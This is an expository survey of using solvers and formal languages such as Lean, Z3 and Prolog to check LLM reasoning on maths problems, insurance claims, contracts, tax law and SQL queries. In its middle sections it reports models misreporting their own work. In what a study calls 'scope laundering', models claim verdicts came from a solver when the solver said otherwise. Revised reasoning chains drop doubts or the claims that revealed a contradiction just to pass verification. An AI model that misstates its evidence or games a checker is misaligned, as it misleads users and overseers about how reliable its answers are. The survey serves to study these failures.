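A misstated problem can lead to a correct proof that doesn't answer the intended question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection that contains open problems written in Lean. Its maintainers periodically run AI systems on these problems, partly to expose faulty statements. By October 2026, the collection had 3,604 statements and had received 511 corrections.

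*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes one of the faults, in a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The statement omitted a standard condition that rules out certain badly behaved spaces. Someone then used such a space to disprove this statement in Lean, but the disproof has no bearing on the conjecture mathematicians meant.

Some problems also leave a blank for the answer. If a question asks which numbers have a certain property, a system could fill the blank with "the numbers that have this property". The resulting theorem is true and easy to prove but useless.

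Sometimes people don't agree on what the original question was. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős stated some of them unclearly, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Problem 124. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof solved a problem Erdős had posed in 1997. But a 1996 paper by Erdős and others had posed a harder version, which the proof did not seem to address.

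Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a mistranslation. According to Bloom, the two sources differed and the formal statement matched one of them. He speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997. None of the checks that compare a formula with its text would have caught that, because the text may have been wrong.

On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle that settled one version of Erdős Problem 728, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that participants in the Erdős Problems forum identified the version they thought he had intended. GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover it, and Aristotle had produced a Lean proof by 6 January.

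Epoch AI, an organization that tests AI systems, now checks translations before anyone attempts a proof. For its benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures, it took 50 formal statements from the *Formal Conjectures* collection and used an automatic pipeline to formalize the rest. Bloom then read each machine-written statement to confirm that it matched the original problem.

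## Whether each step follows or is merely not contradicted

Even a faithful translation helps little if the language model's conclusion does not follow. Some systems therefore reverse the usual roles, so that the language model reasons in ordinary sentences and a solver checks each step.

How much this achieves depends on what the system has the solver check. In the version of Ana's policy that covers emergencies abroad, her file neither supports nor rules out the claim that the treatment in Boston was an emergency.

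### Two questions for the solver

*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for checking the next claim, q, against the formulas that the system has accepted so far, Φ. The solver runs twice, once to test whether Φ and q can be true together and once to test whether Φ and ¬q can.

| Φ with q | Φ with ¬q | Status of q | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | Entailed | The policy covers the first Lisbon bill |
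| Impossible | Possible | Contradicted | The policy excludes the first Lisbon bill |
| Possible | Possible | Undetermined | The treatment in Boston was an emergency |
| Impossible | Impossible | None, because Φ contradicts itself | Any claim, if Φ places bill 2 both abroad and not abroad |

An entailed claim is true in every situation where Φ is true, and a contradicted claim is false in every such situation. A claim is consistent with Φ if the two can be true together, so entailed and undetermined claims are both consistent with Φ.

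Any claim follows from contradictory premises, so *Sequent-Prover* (2026) counts a claim as entailed only if the premises can all be true together. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires a valid step to be both consistent with the premises and entailed by them.

A checker that tests only for consistency would accept either the claim that Ana's treatment in Boston was an emergency or the claim that it was not. Whichever claim comes first becomes part of Φ, and the checker then rejects the other as a contradiction. Whether Ana received €1,520 or €800 would depend on which claim the language model wrote first.

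An entailment test rejects both claims. It can also show why, because the solver has found a situation in which everything in Φ is true and the claim is false. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns such counterexamples. In Ana's case, a counterexample would be a planned operation in Boston, from which a clerk would know what to ask the hospital.

The two tests agree when only one situation fits Φ, because a claim that is true in *some* fitting situation is then true in *all* of them. A logic puzzle with a single solution meets this condition once the solver has all the clues. An insurance file almost never does, because it leaves out so much about the customer's life.

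### A checker that looks only for contradictions

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks only that each step is not contradicted, mainly in puzzles where clues determine who owns which pet and lives in which house. A language model makes one claim at a time, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". Ordinary software keeps a grid of the values still open for each person. If the grid has already ruled out the claim, the software reports a contradiction and the model tries again. Otherwise, the software accepts the claim, crosses the value off for everyone else and fills in any cell with only one value left. A second version also gives the model a hint after each accepted claim, naming an unsolved cell with the fewest remaining options.

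Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that an invented claim can pass if it fits the claims already accepted. By their description, the grid starts with every value open. One of their puzzles has the clue that Bob lives in the blue house. If the model began by claiming that Bob's house is red, nothing on the grid would rule that out. The model would then receive the message "Correct deduction accepted", even though the test had shown only that the claim didn't contradict the grid.

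They tested the system with Claude Haiku, a small model. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| Problems | Number | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Checking | Checking and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own logic puzzles | 14 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Published logic puzzles | 35 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 34 |
| Law school questions | 15 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Scheduling | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
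| Arithmetic | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Finance | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The samples are small, and only the logic puzzles and perhaps the scheduling problems show a large advantage. Even there, the scores of zero are hard to believe. Chain of thought solved none of the 18 published puzzles that involve only two houses. In a separate test with the larger model Claude Sonnet, the other methods scored zero because the software that read the answers could not handle Sonnet's longer replies. The same fault may have affected the scoring of Haiku's chains of thought.

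Usmanova and colleagues also tested the checking and the hints separately, on six puzzles with three runs each. The model solved the puzzle in all 18 runs with hints alone and in 13 with checking alone, so most of the benefit came from telling the model where to look next. The model made no contradictory claims in the runs with hints, so the checker had nothing to catch. When it failed without hints, it was repeating itself without making progress.

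Some of the reasoning may also have come from the hints. In a sample run, one hint limits Alice's color to {Red} and another limits her pet to {Cat}, which gives the answers. The hint about the pet depends on a clue about the red house, so the software may contain more of the clues than the description suggests. If so, it might catch the false claim about Bob after all.

### VeriCoT and the case of Charlie

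Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use both tests. Their system, VeriCoT, checks a finished chain of thought as follows:

1. A language model formalizes the next step. If repeated attempts fail, the system marks the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver tests whether the formulas accepted so far contradict the step. If they do, the system rejects it.
3. The solver tests whether those formulas entail the step. If they do, the system accepts it.
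4. If the step is undetermined, a language model supplies premises from the question, the source documents or common sense, and formalizes them. The system discards any that contradict what it has already accepted.
5. The solver tests again whether the step follows. If it still does not, the system marks it "ungrounded".

A chain of thought passes only if every step does. The system starts with no formulas, so even facts that the source states must be supplied as premises.

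In the main example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. Under the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

| Step in the chain of thought | Supplied premise | Origin of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
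| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Source document |
| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

The solver helps in the last three rows, for example by confirming that a rule for everyone under 21 also covers everyone aged 18 or under. It adds nothing in the first row, because every statement entails itself, so that step is only as good as the language model's reading of the question. One printed version of the example includes only the fact that Charlie lives with Bob. If that was all the question contained, the model would have invented the premise that Bob is Charlie's parent, and the solver would still accept the step.

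Feng and colleagues also discuss what would happen if the second step said that Charlie is "at most 15". They write that the premise about age contradicts this claim, so VeriCoT would report an inconsistency. But the premise gives only an upper limit:

age ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18

An age of 10 satisfies both this limit and the claim. An age of 17 satisfies the limit but not the claim. So the claim is undetermined: the premises don't support it, but they don't refute it either. To refute it, the system would need a lower limit as well, such as

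age ≥ 2023 − 2005 − 1 = 17.

The distinction matters because VeriCoT rejects a contradicted step immediately but asks a language model for more premises when a step is undetermined. Suppose the model supplied the premise that Charlie attends a school that takes only children up to 15. That premise is consistent with everything accepted so far and entails the claim, so the solver would accept the step. The final answer would still be right, since a 15-year-old is under 21.

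A step can contradict the source without contradicting the formulas. In another of the paper's examples, a chain of thought claims that the mouse eats the tiger and no other animal eats anything, but the source says that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT rejects the step as ungrounded rather than contradicted, because no earlier step had needed the sentence about the rabbit, so the system had not added it to the premises.

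### What passing the check means

The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on ProofWriter's puzzles, biomedical questions from BioASQ and questions about US tax law. The figures for chains that failed can be calculated from the other figures.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among those that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
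| Right answers among those that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Right answers overall | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Chains that passed without supplied premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Passing the check is good evidence that a ProofWriter answer is right, but much weaker evidence for a biomedical or tax answer. The roughly 86 biomedical chains that passed contained only two or three more right answers than expected from the overall accuracy, and the roughly 56 tax chains that passed contained about four more. Both differences could be due to chance. Failing the check is very weak evidence that a biomedical or tax answer is wrong, since about four in five of the rejected chains ended in the right answer.

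ProofWriter was also an easier test than usual because Feng and colleagues used only statements that are definitely true or false. They left out the statements whose correct label is "Unknown", where mistaking "consistent" for "entailed" would directly produce a wrong answer.

The last row shows that without supplied premises, the pass rate was between 9 and 25 times lower, and only about two of the 367 tax chains passed. This happened even though the procedure was more lenient, testing for entailment only when a step was supposed to be an inference and otherwise testing only for consistency. People and language models leave many facts unstated when they reason, such as that a mouse and a tiger are different animals, but a solver has to be given these facts explicitly.

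So for most of this reasoning, a language model has to add premises before the solver can confirm anything. VeriCoT can use another language model to judge whether those premises are acceptable. In the tax chains, this judge rated 93.5% of the premises attributed to the source as supported by it and 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. The paper reports these figures without a human check of the judgments.

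### Revising until the chain passes

VeriCoT can also return its error reports to the language model, which then revises its chain of thought. This raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Overall answer accuracy barely changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two sets, so the revisions mostly made the chains easier to verify.

In one tax example, the original chain included the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT could not translate "might", so the model dropped the remark, and the revised chain passed. Feng and colleagues regard the remark as unnecessary, and they may be right in this case. But an auditor might well want to see such doubts, and a system that rewards translatable sentences will tend to remove them.

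One biomedical example concerned whether connexin hemichannels, a type of channel in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. The chain of thought included the claim that they let large drug molecules through. According to the premises, these channels pass only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and large drug molecules are heavier than that. VeriCoT correctly reported a contradiction.

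The revised chain, which Feng and colleagues present as verified, makes the argument with a particular channel called Cx43. Its premises are that

- Cx43 lets large molecules through,
- Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel,
- connexin hemichannels pass nothing above 1,000 daltons, and
- large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

These formulas can all be true only if there are no Cx43 channels or no large molecules. The solver finds no contradiction because none of the formulas requires a large molecule to exist. The original conflict remains, but the revised chain omits the claim that exposed it.

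### Right answers and valid steps

VeriCoT's main results measure whether final answers are correct, not whether each step is valid. A correct answer is only a proxy for correct reasoning, as the case where Charlie is 15 shows. A chain that passes and gives the right answer can still rest on a false premise, and the 94.1% figure would include it as a success.

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured whether each step follows separately from whether it is merely not contradicted. In their system, the language model names the premises behind each step, and the solver receives only those premises. A claim that failed its own check cannot support a later one. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar test and lists invented facts separately from premises that are relevant but insufficient.

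On FOLIO, a small open model answered 88.9% of the questions correctly but scored only 64.5% on whether its steps followed from the premises it cited. It scored 38.9% on a stricter measure, which also required it to correctly apply the logical rule it cited for each step. Training the model on the solver's verdicts raised these two step scores to 82.6% and 59.7%, but raised the share of correct answers by only two points.

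The premises in this study's problems were already in logical notation, so mistranslation alone does not explain the gap. But all the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the gap may well be smaller for the leading models of late 2026.

### FoVer and the value of background knowledge

Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, compared a solver's verdicts with human judgments of the reasoning itself. In FoVer, a language model translates a piece of reasoning into Python code for the solver Z3, and may add a separate list of "common knowledge" that the conclusion needs. The solver then runs both tests on each conclusion and reports whether the conclusion is entailed, contradicted or undetermined.

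The test used 240 answers that language models had written to questions from two collections, StrategyQA and MuSiQue. People had already labelled whether the reasoning in each answer was logically correct, and the table shows how often each method agreed with their labels. "Asked directly" means that the language model judged the reasoning without a solver. A program that did not run counted as wrong.

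| Questions and model | Asked directly | FoVer without common knowledge | FoVer with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| StrategyQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 55.0% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% |

Adding common knowledge brought the solver closer to the human verdicts in all four cases. This result is the best argument for supplying premises, because people also rely on unstated background knowledge when they judge whether a conclusion follows, and a checker without that knowledge rejects a lot of good reasoning. FoVer did better than the language model alone on MuSiQue, which asks about concrete facts, but worse on StrategyQA, where the wording is often vague. Part of the reason it did worse is that 17% to 28% of the programs did not run.

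To guard against bad premises, FoVer stops with an error if the added knowledge contradicts the text or includes the conclusion itself. Pei and colleagues found no case where the conclusion had been added, but GPT-5 added it 59 times in a later experiment by Kim and colleagues. As described, the second safeguard checks for the conclusion itself, so a premise that rewords it might get through. A stricter version would use the solver to check whether the added knowledge alone entails the conclusion. This would also flag some legitimate additions, but a person could review them.

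The check for contradictions was useful on ProofWriter, where the texts describe worlds in which mice eat tigers. Common knowledge doesn't help there and often conflicts with the text. With GPT-4o, adding common knowledge reduced the share of programs that ran from 97% to 91%, but the accuracy of those that ran hardly changed (98.5% without it and 98.4% with it). The harmful additions mostly led to an error message instead of a wrong answer. The check only catches added premises that conflict with the text, so it would miss the error if a language model added to Ana's file that her treatment in Boston was an emergency.

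## When the text does not settle the question

Ana's insurer takes the €500 excess once, from the total of her covered bills. Suppose the policy doesn't make this clear and only promises 80% of hospital costs above an excess of €500. A program that first adds up the two Lisbon bills prints 800, and one that subtracts the excess from each bill prints 560. Both programs use the right facts, and each faithfully translates one reading of the policy, so running them doesn't show which reading is right.

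A careful reader can use the policy alone to correct a translation error such as the line `0.80 * covered - 500`, which is wrong under both readings. But to resolve the doubt about the excess, the reader has to look elsewhere, for example at how the insurer paid earlier claims. European Union law requires courts to read unclear terms in consumer contracts in the customer's favour, which would mean €800, but that rule isn't in the policy either.

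### One provision, several formalizations

People who formalize the same law often disagree. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalized the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. In a second phase, 26% to 53% matched in meaning. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) says the coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms.

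Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used the solver Z3 to find such disagreements between language models. Nine models each formalized ten provisions of EU law. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine, matched the concepts across versions. Z3 then listed the combinations of facts on which two versions gave different results. Only about half of the 304 pairs of versions with enough concepts in common were equivalent.

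One disagreement was about the EU's ban on AI systems that infer people's race from biometric data. The ban has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models read the exception as covering any use by the police, and four others read it as covering police use only if the police acquired the data lawfully. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause.

Another disagreement came from a plain mistake. Under EU consumer law, a business that claims to have negotiated a term with a customer has to prove it. Kimi K2.5 turned this rule into an extra condition that customers had to meet before they could challenge the term. The solver reports both kinds of disagreement in the same way, so someone who knows the law has to tell them apart. It reports nothing when all the models make the same mistake or happen to choose the same reading.

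The cause of a wrong result can be unclear even with a court judgment for comparison. *Ambiguity is the last thing you need* (2024) compares judgments with programs that a language model wrote from the disputed contracts. In one case, between a bank and a charitable foundation, the program and the court disagreed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the unclear wording had misled it.

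A pipeline that formalizes a text only once gives no sign that another reading exists. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about the American judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A judge would normally compare several definitions and justify choosing one, but asking a model for *the* meaning assumes there is only one.

### Confidentiality agreements under strict logic

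Contracts also rely on unwritten assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these assumptions matter using ContractNLI, a collection that pairs passages from 607 real non-disclosure agreements with statements that a passage may support or contradict. The original labels reflect how a person would interpret the contract.

Wang and colleagues replaced them with strictly logical labels: entailed, contradicted or "neutral", meaning undetermined. The new definitions moved 71 labels from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral. Only 20 labels changed in any other way.

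In one example, the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Under the new labels, it does not follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose.

The study gives three different sizes for its dataset. The text mentions 400 relabelled examples, the label counts add up to 500 (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral), and the final set has 610. The last two figures are consistent, because the researchers added variants of some neutral examples that supplied the missing assumption and so were entailed or contradicted. If there were 110 variants, the 295 neutral examples would make up 48% of the final set, which is the share the study reports for its most common label. The figure of 400 remains unexplained. If 500 is right, the original labels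 included 210 entailed statements, and the strict definition turned a third of them neutral.

Labeling still required judgment, even with strict definitions. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician decided the rest. Most disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

Some of the final labels are debatable too. One passage requires the recipient to return all tangible information and confirm the destruction of electronic copies. According to the label, this contradicts the statement that the recipient may retain some confidential information. But the recipient's employees could still remember some of it, so the contradiction also depends on an unstated assumption.

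### What the solver changed

Five language models then classified the examples in three ways. In the direct method, the model received the annotators' guidelines and chose a label. In the other two, the model first translated the passage and the statement into first-order logic, and then either the same model or Z3 reasoned over the formulas. The last column shows how often a model had still not produced a usable Z3 program after three rounds of repair.

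| Model | Direct | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Z3 improved accuracy over direct answers only for Claude. With Z3, DeepSeek and Llama did worse than if they had labelled everything neutral. Unusable programs explain part of the drop, because they seem to count as wrong answers. But even among DeepSeek's usable programs, only about 59% gave the right label.

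The solver reduced unwarranted "entailed" verdicts for every model. Claude's direct answers wrongly called a neutral statement entailed in 20.3% of all cases. The rate fell to 8.9% when Claude reasoned over formulas and to 3.9% with Z3.

The last figure may be too low. The errors listed for Claude with Z3 add up to 12.0% of cases, but an accuracy of 74.5% means 25.5% were wrong. If all the missing errors were unwarranted "entailed" verdicts, the true figure would be 17.4%, which is still an improvement on 20.3%, but a much smaller one.

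The opposite error, labelling entailed statements neutral, became more common with Z3. Qwen's error rate rose from 1.3% to 14.9% and Llama's from 4.2% to 27.3%, while Claude's rose only from 2.5% to 5.4%.

### Three kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues call the most worrying failure "scope laundering". The model presents "entailed" or "contradicted" as the result of formal reasoning, but Z3 returns "neutral" for the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. The prompt may have encouraged this failure because it told the model to classify by running the solver, although the method was meant to show how the model itself reasoned over the formulas.

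These rates count only the verdicts that differ from Z3's, so they miss any invented solver result that happens to match. Some of the mismatched verdicts may be right, since verdicts were more accurate when Claude reasoned over the formulas than when Z3 did. But a user who thinks a solver produced the verdict is mistaken about the evidence for it. A system can prevent this by having ordinary software run the solver and record its output.

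In "implicit constraint blindness", the model overlooks something that its own formulas imply, and Z3 finds it. For example, a formula might state that no covered bill comes from abroad:

¬∃x (Abroad(x) ∧ Covered(x)).

It follows that every bill from abroad is uncovered, although the formula contains no "for every". This failure was less common, ranging from 0.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.4% for Claude.

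In "program synthesis failures", the model writes faulty code for Z3. Llama often mixed Python with Z3's input language, and several models confused different types of object. The study reports a code error rate of roughly 25.5% for Claude, but Claude's share of wrong classifications is the same, so it is unclear how often its code was faulty.

The models also invented premises. One contract requires each party to return materials on request within a set number of days, but leaves the number blank. The formalization added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the end of the contract, none of which were in the passage. The prompt called for assumptions from the legal context, but the annotation guidelines ruled out outside legal knowledge, so a model that followed the prompt could get the label wrong.

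### Is the solver too cautious?

One view is that a "neutral" verdict is useful because it exposes a missing assumption. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict, so that a lawyer has to consider only those. In Ana's case, the solver would return "neutral" for a payout of €800, and the missing assumption would be that the excess applies once to the whole claim. The insurer could then confirm or reject that assumption. In VeriCoT, a language model supplies the premises instead.

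The other view is that a solver rejects inferences that any lawyer would accept. One passage protects all disclosed information, regardless of how a party discloses or records it. Under the strict labels, it doesn't follow that confidential information may include something a party said aloud, though few lawyers would hesitate to infer this. Unstated terms are not arbitrary, either. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that different legal actors and methods of interpretation could work out from the context which term the parties would have written.

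Both views fit the evidence, because some of the 71 relabelled statements involve real gaps, such as whether a purpose appears in the agreement or only in an email, and others involve pedantic ones, such as whether "any way or form" includes speech. A solver treats these gaps alike, so a lawyer would have to sort through them, and Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested how much work that would be.

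### Tax law as logic programs

Tax law looks like a better subject for a solver, since much of it consists of explicit rules and arithmetic. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 invented cases from a collection called SARA, each asking how much tax someone owes. SARA's creators had edited the nine accompanying sections of the US tax code to make them self-contained and unambiguous, so the experiment measures translation and calculation with most of the doubt about what the law means already removed.

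In one version, the language model calculated the tax directly. In another, it translated the statutes and the facts of the case into Prolog. In a third, people had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples. If a program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system abstained.

The researchers also estimated what mistakes would cost:

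- An overpayment costs the amount overpaid.
- An underpayment costs 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due.
- An abstention costs $270, the average American's expense for filing taxes.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
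| GPT-5, translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3, translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |

When GPT-5 translated everything, it gave fewer correct answers than when it answered directly, but the estimated cost was lower because it misstated the tax due less often. A few large mistakes can dominate these averages, and the margin of error for GPT-5's direct answers is about $288. With the human translation of the statutes, GPT-5's five abstentions account for $13.50 of the $16.

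Requiring two methods to agree reduced errors further. With GPT-4.1, an older model, the system accepted an answer only if a direct calculation and a Prolog program with the human-written rules both produced it. It gave 47 correct answers and no wrong ones, and it abstained on the other 53 cases, which brought the average cost to $143.

The system abstains when a program breaks or answers conflict, not when the law is unclear. If a statute has two readings, a program for either one will run, so a single program gives no reason to abstain. Two attempts based on the same reading will also agree.

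### Newer models and less tidy law

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the comparison with twelve models and the human-written Prolog rules. Every model did better on tax amounts with Prolog, though GPT-4o improved from 10% to 82% and GPT-5.1 only from 82% to 83%. But on yes-or-no questions about the same statutes, all twelve did better when they answered directly.

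Some of the direct answers may have come from memory. Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original wording of a SARA case from among close paraphrases, which suggests that it had seen the test in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that required a calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly but stayed at 95% with Prolog. The new test may also have been harder, because its false statements gave amounts only 1% to 5% away from the right one.

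In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models translate the law as well as the facts into Prolog. On 35 especially difficult tax calculations, this raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 16% to 44% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 41% to 22%. With so few cases, each figure could be off by about 15 points.

The kind of error depended on the area of law. Dou and colleagues examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all got wrong on every attempt. When the models wrote Prolog without examples, 52% of the errors in the tax calculations were wrong facts and 35% were wrong rules. For state housing law, 94% were wrong rules. The researchers compared each program with a single reference program, so some of the rules they counted as wrong could be defensible readings of the law.

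The best results with recent models come from texts that leave less to interpret. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) formalized US tax forms and their instructions, partly because the instructions need much less legal interpretation than statutes. They tested the programs on tax returns by certified accountants. With web search but no program, GPT-6 got 66% of the returns exactly right. It got 95% right when it translated the forms into a program in one pass, and 100% after repairs based on a separate set of returns. The percentages imply that it was tested on 50 returns without a program and 40 with one, so the comparison isn't exact.

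Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's formulas for individual lines of a form with the reference program. They proved 43 equivalent and found a counterexample for each of the other seven. Six of the mismatches were Claude's mistakes, and the seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. All seven were translation errors, and the instructions were clear enough to show which formula was right.

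### When the facts conflict

Sometimes the law is clear but the case description is incomplete or contradicts itself. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, changed SARA cases by removing a necessary fact, such as someone's income, or adding a contradictory one, such as a statement that a couple files both jointly and separately. The models calculated the tax directly and could abstain.

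The four most accurate models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.7-Plus, handled missing facts well, giving the original answer in less than 2% of those cases. But when facts contradicted each other, they gave the original answer without warning in 63% to 76% of cases and abstained in at most 15%.

The same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when given a separate prompt to check only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. Abstaining whenever this check found a conflict lowered accuracy on the unchanged cases by at most about five points.

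A solver would not necessarily do better. It can detect the conflict only if the extracted facts include both statements and the rules make them incompatible. If the language model records only that the couple files separately, the contradiction is lost during extraction and the program runs normally.

### Comparing a reading with practice

If the text is unclear, we can at least find out how people apply it. Bae did this for a Korean rule on which companies count as small or medium-sized. When the limits changed in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that already had this status keep it until 31 March 2018. Lawyers can read the provision to mean either that a company still too large on that date lost the status or that it received another three years.

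Bae wrote a program based on the first reading and compared its results with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports, covering 10,901 company-years. The two readings gave different results in 189 company-years, and the reports matched Bae's reading in 130 of those. This is evidence about how companies understood the rule, but not about what a court would decide.

Most tests of legal programs check them against answers from someone who has read the same law. If Bae had graded programs only against the first reading, a program that followed the second reading would have been marked wrong in all 189 company-years, including the 59 in which the companies' own reports did not support Bae.

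## Right answers the program did not earn

A program can print the right payout and still be wrong. Suppose the language model extracts every fact in Ana's claim correctly and then writes this line:

```
payout = (1200 + 900 + 300) / 3
```

The interpreter prints 800.0, which is what the insurer owes her. But the program got that number by averaging her three bills, including the one from Boston, without applying the excess or the 80%, so it will almost certainly give the wrong amount for the next customer.

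A test that scores only the final answer gives this program full marks. If developers use such scores to train a language model, they reward the average as much as the correct formula. How often a wrong program gets the right answer depends on how many answers are possible. A program unrelated to the policy will rarely produce the exact payout, but it could easily be right half the time when the question is whether the policy covers a bill.

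### Changing the inputs

Running a program again on different inputs can reveal that its right answer was luck. The table compares three faulty programs on Ana's claim and on altered versions of it. One takes the average, one skips the second bill only because it comes second, and one applies the right formula but omits the `max` that stops the payout from going below zero.

| Change to the claim | Right payout | Average | Skips second bill | No `max` |
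|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €800 | €800 | €800 | €800 |
| Boston bill rises to €1,200 | €800 | €900 | €800 | €800 |
| Boston bill comes first | €800 | €800 | €560 | €800 |
| First Lisbon bill falls to €100 | €0 | €433 | €0 | −€80 |

No single change exposes all three errors. A tester who altered only the amounts would never notice the program that skips the second bill.

Someone also has to know the right payout for each altered claim. That is easy for the second and third rows, because under this policy neither the size of a foreign bill nor the order of the bills affects the payout. The last row requires a hand calculation or a second, already trusted program.

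### Database queries

Database queries are the most thoroughly studied case of programs that get the right answer by luck. A query is a short program, usually written in SQL, that returns rows from a database. In the usual test, a language model turns a question in ordinary language into a query, and software compares the rows that query returns with those from a human-written reference query.

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) gives the example of a search for people named Alice who are at least 34. The correct condition is `AGE >= 34`. A query with `AGE > 34` returns the same rows unless the database contains an Alice who is exactly 34.

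To find databases that expose such errors, they made about 94 altered versions of each reference query, such as by changing a number or dropping a condition. They then generated random databases that included values close to those in the query, and kept a database only if it exposed an altered query that earlier databases had missed. A single database exposed 95% of the altered queries, while 1,000 random ones exposed more than 99%. Some of the remaining alterations could not change the result, such as replacing "more than 1" with "not 1" for a count that could never be zero.

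Those errors were artificial, but *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) examined queries from ten real systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used test. For each query that had passed, a solver searched for a small database on which the query and the reference gave different results. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The system that had ranked first had 1,094 passing queries, and the solver found that 207 of them differed from the reference.

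In a sample of 50 of these differences, the generated query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. Most of the others were due to the reference query. If the same 26% applied to all 207 differences, about 54 wrong queries would have passed by luck, or 5% of all the queries that passed. That estimate has a wide margin of error because the sample was small.

One question asked for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a particular blood test. The query should have excluded the results `-` and `+-`, but the reference query, written by a person, used the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database software treats the second half of that condition as false, so the reference excludes only `-`. It still returned the same date as the generated query, 28 August 1989, so in this case the person's query was right by luck. All ten systems had written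 something different from the reference.

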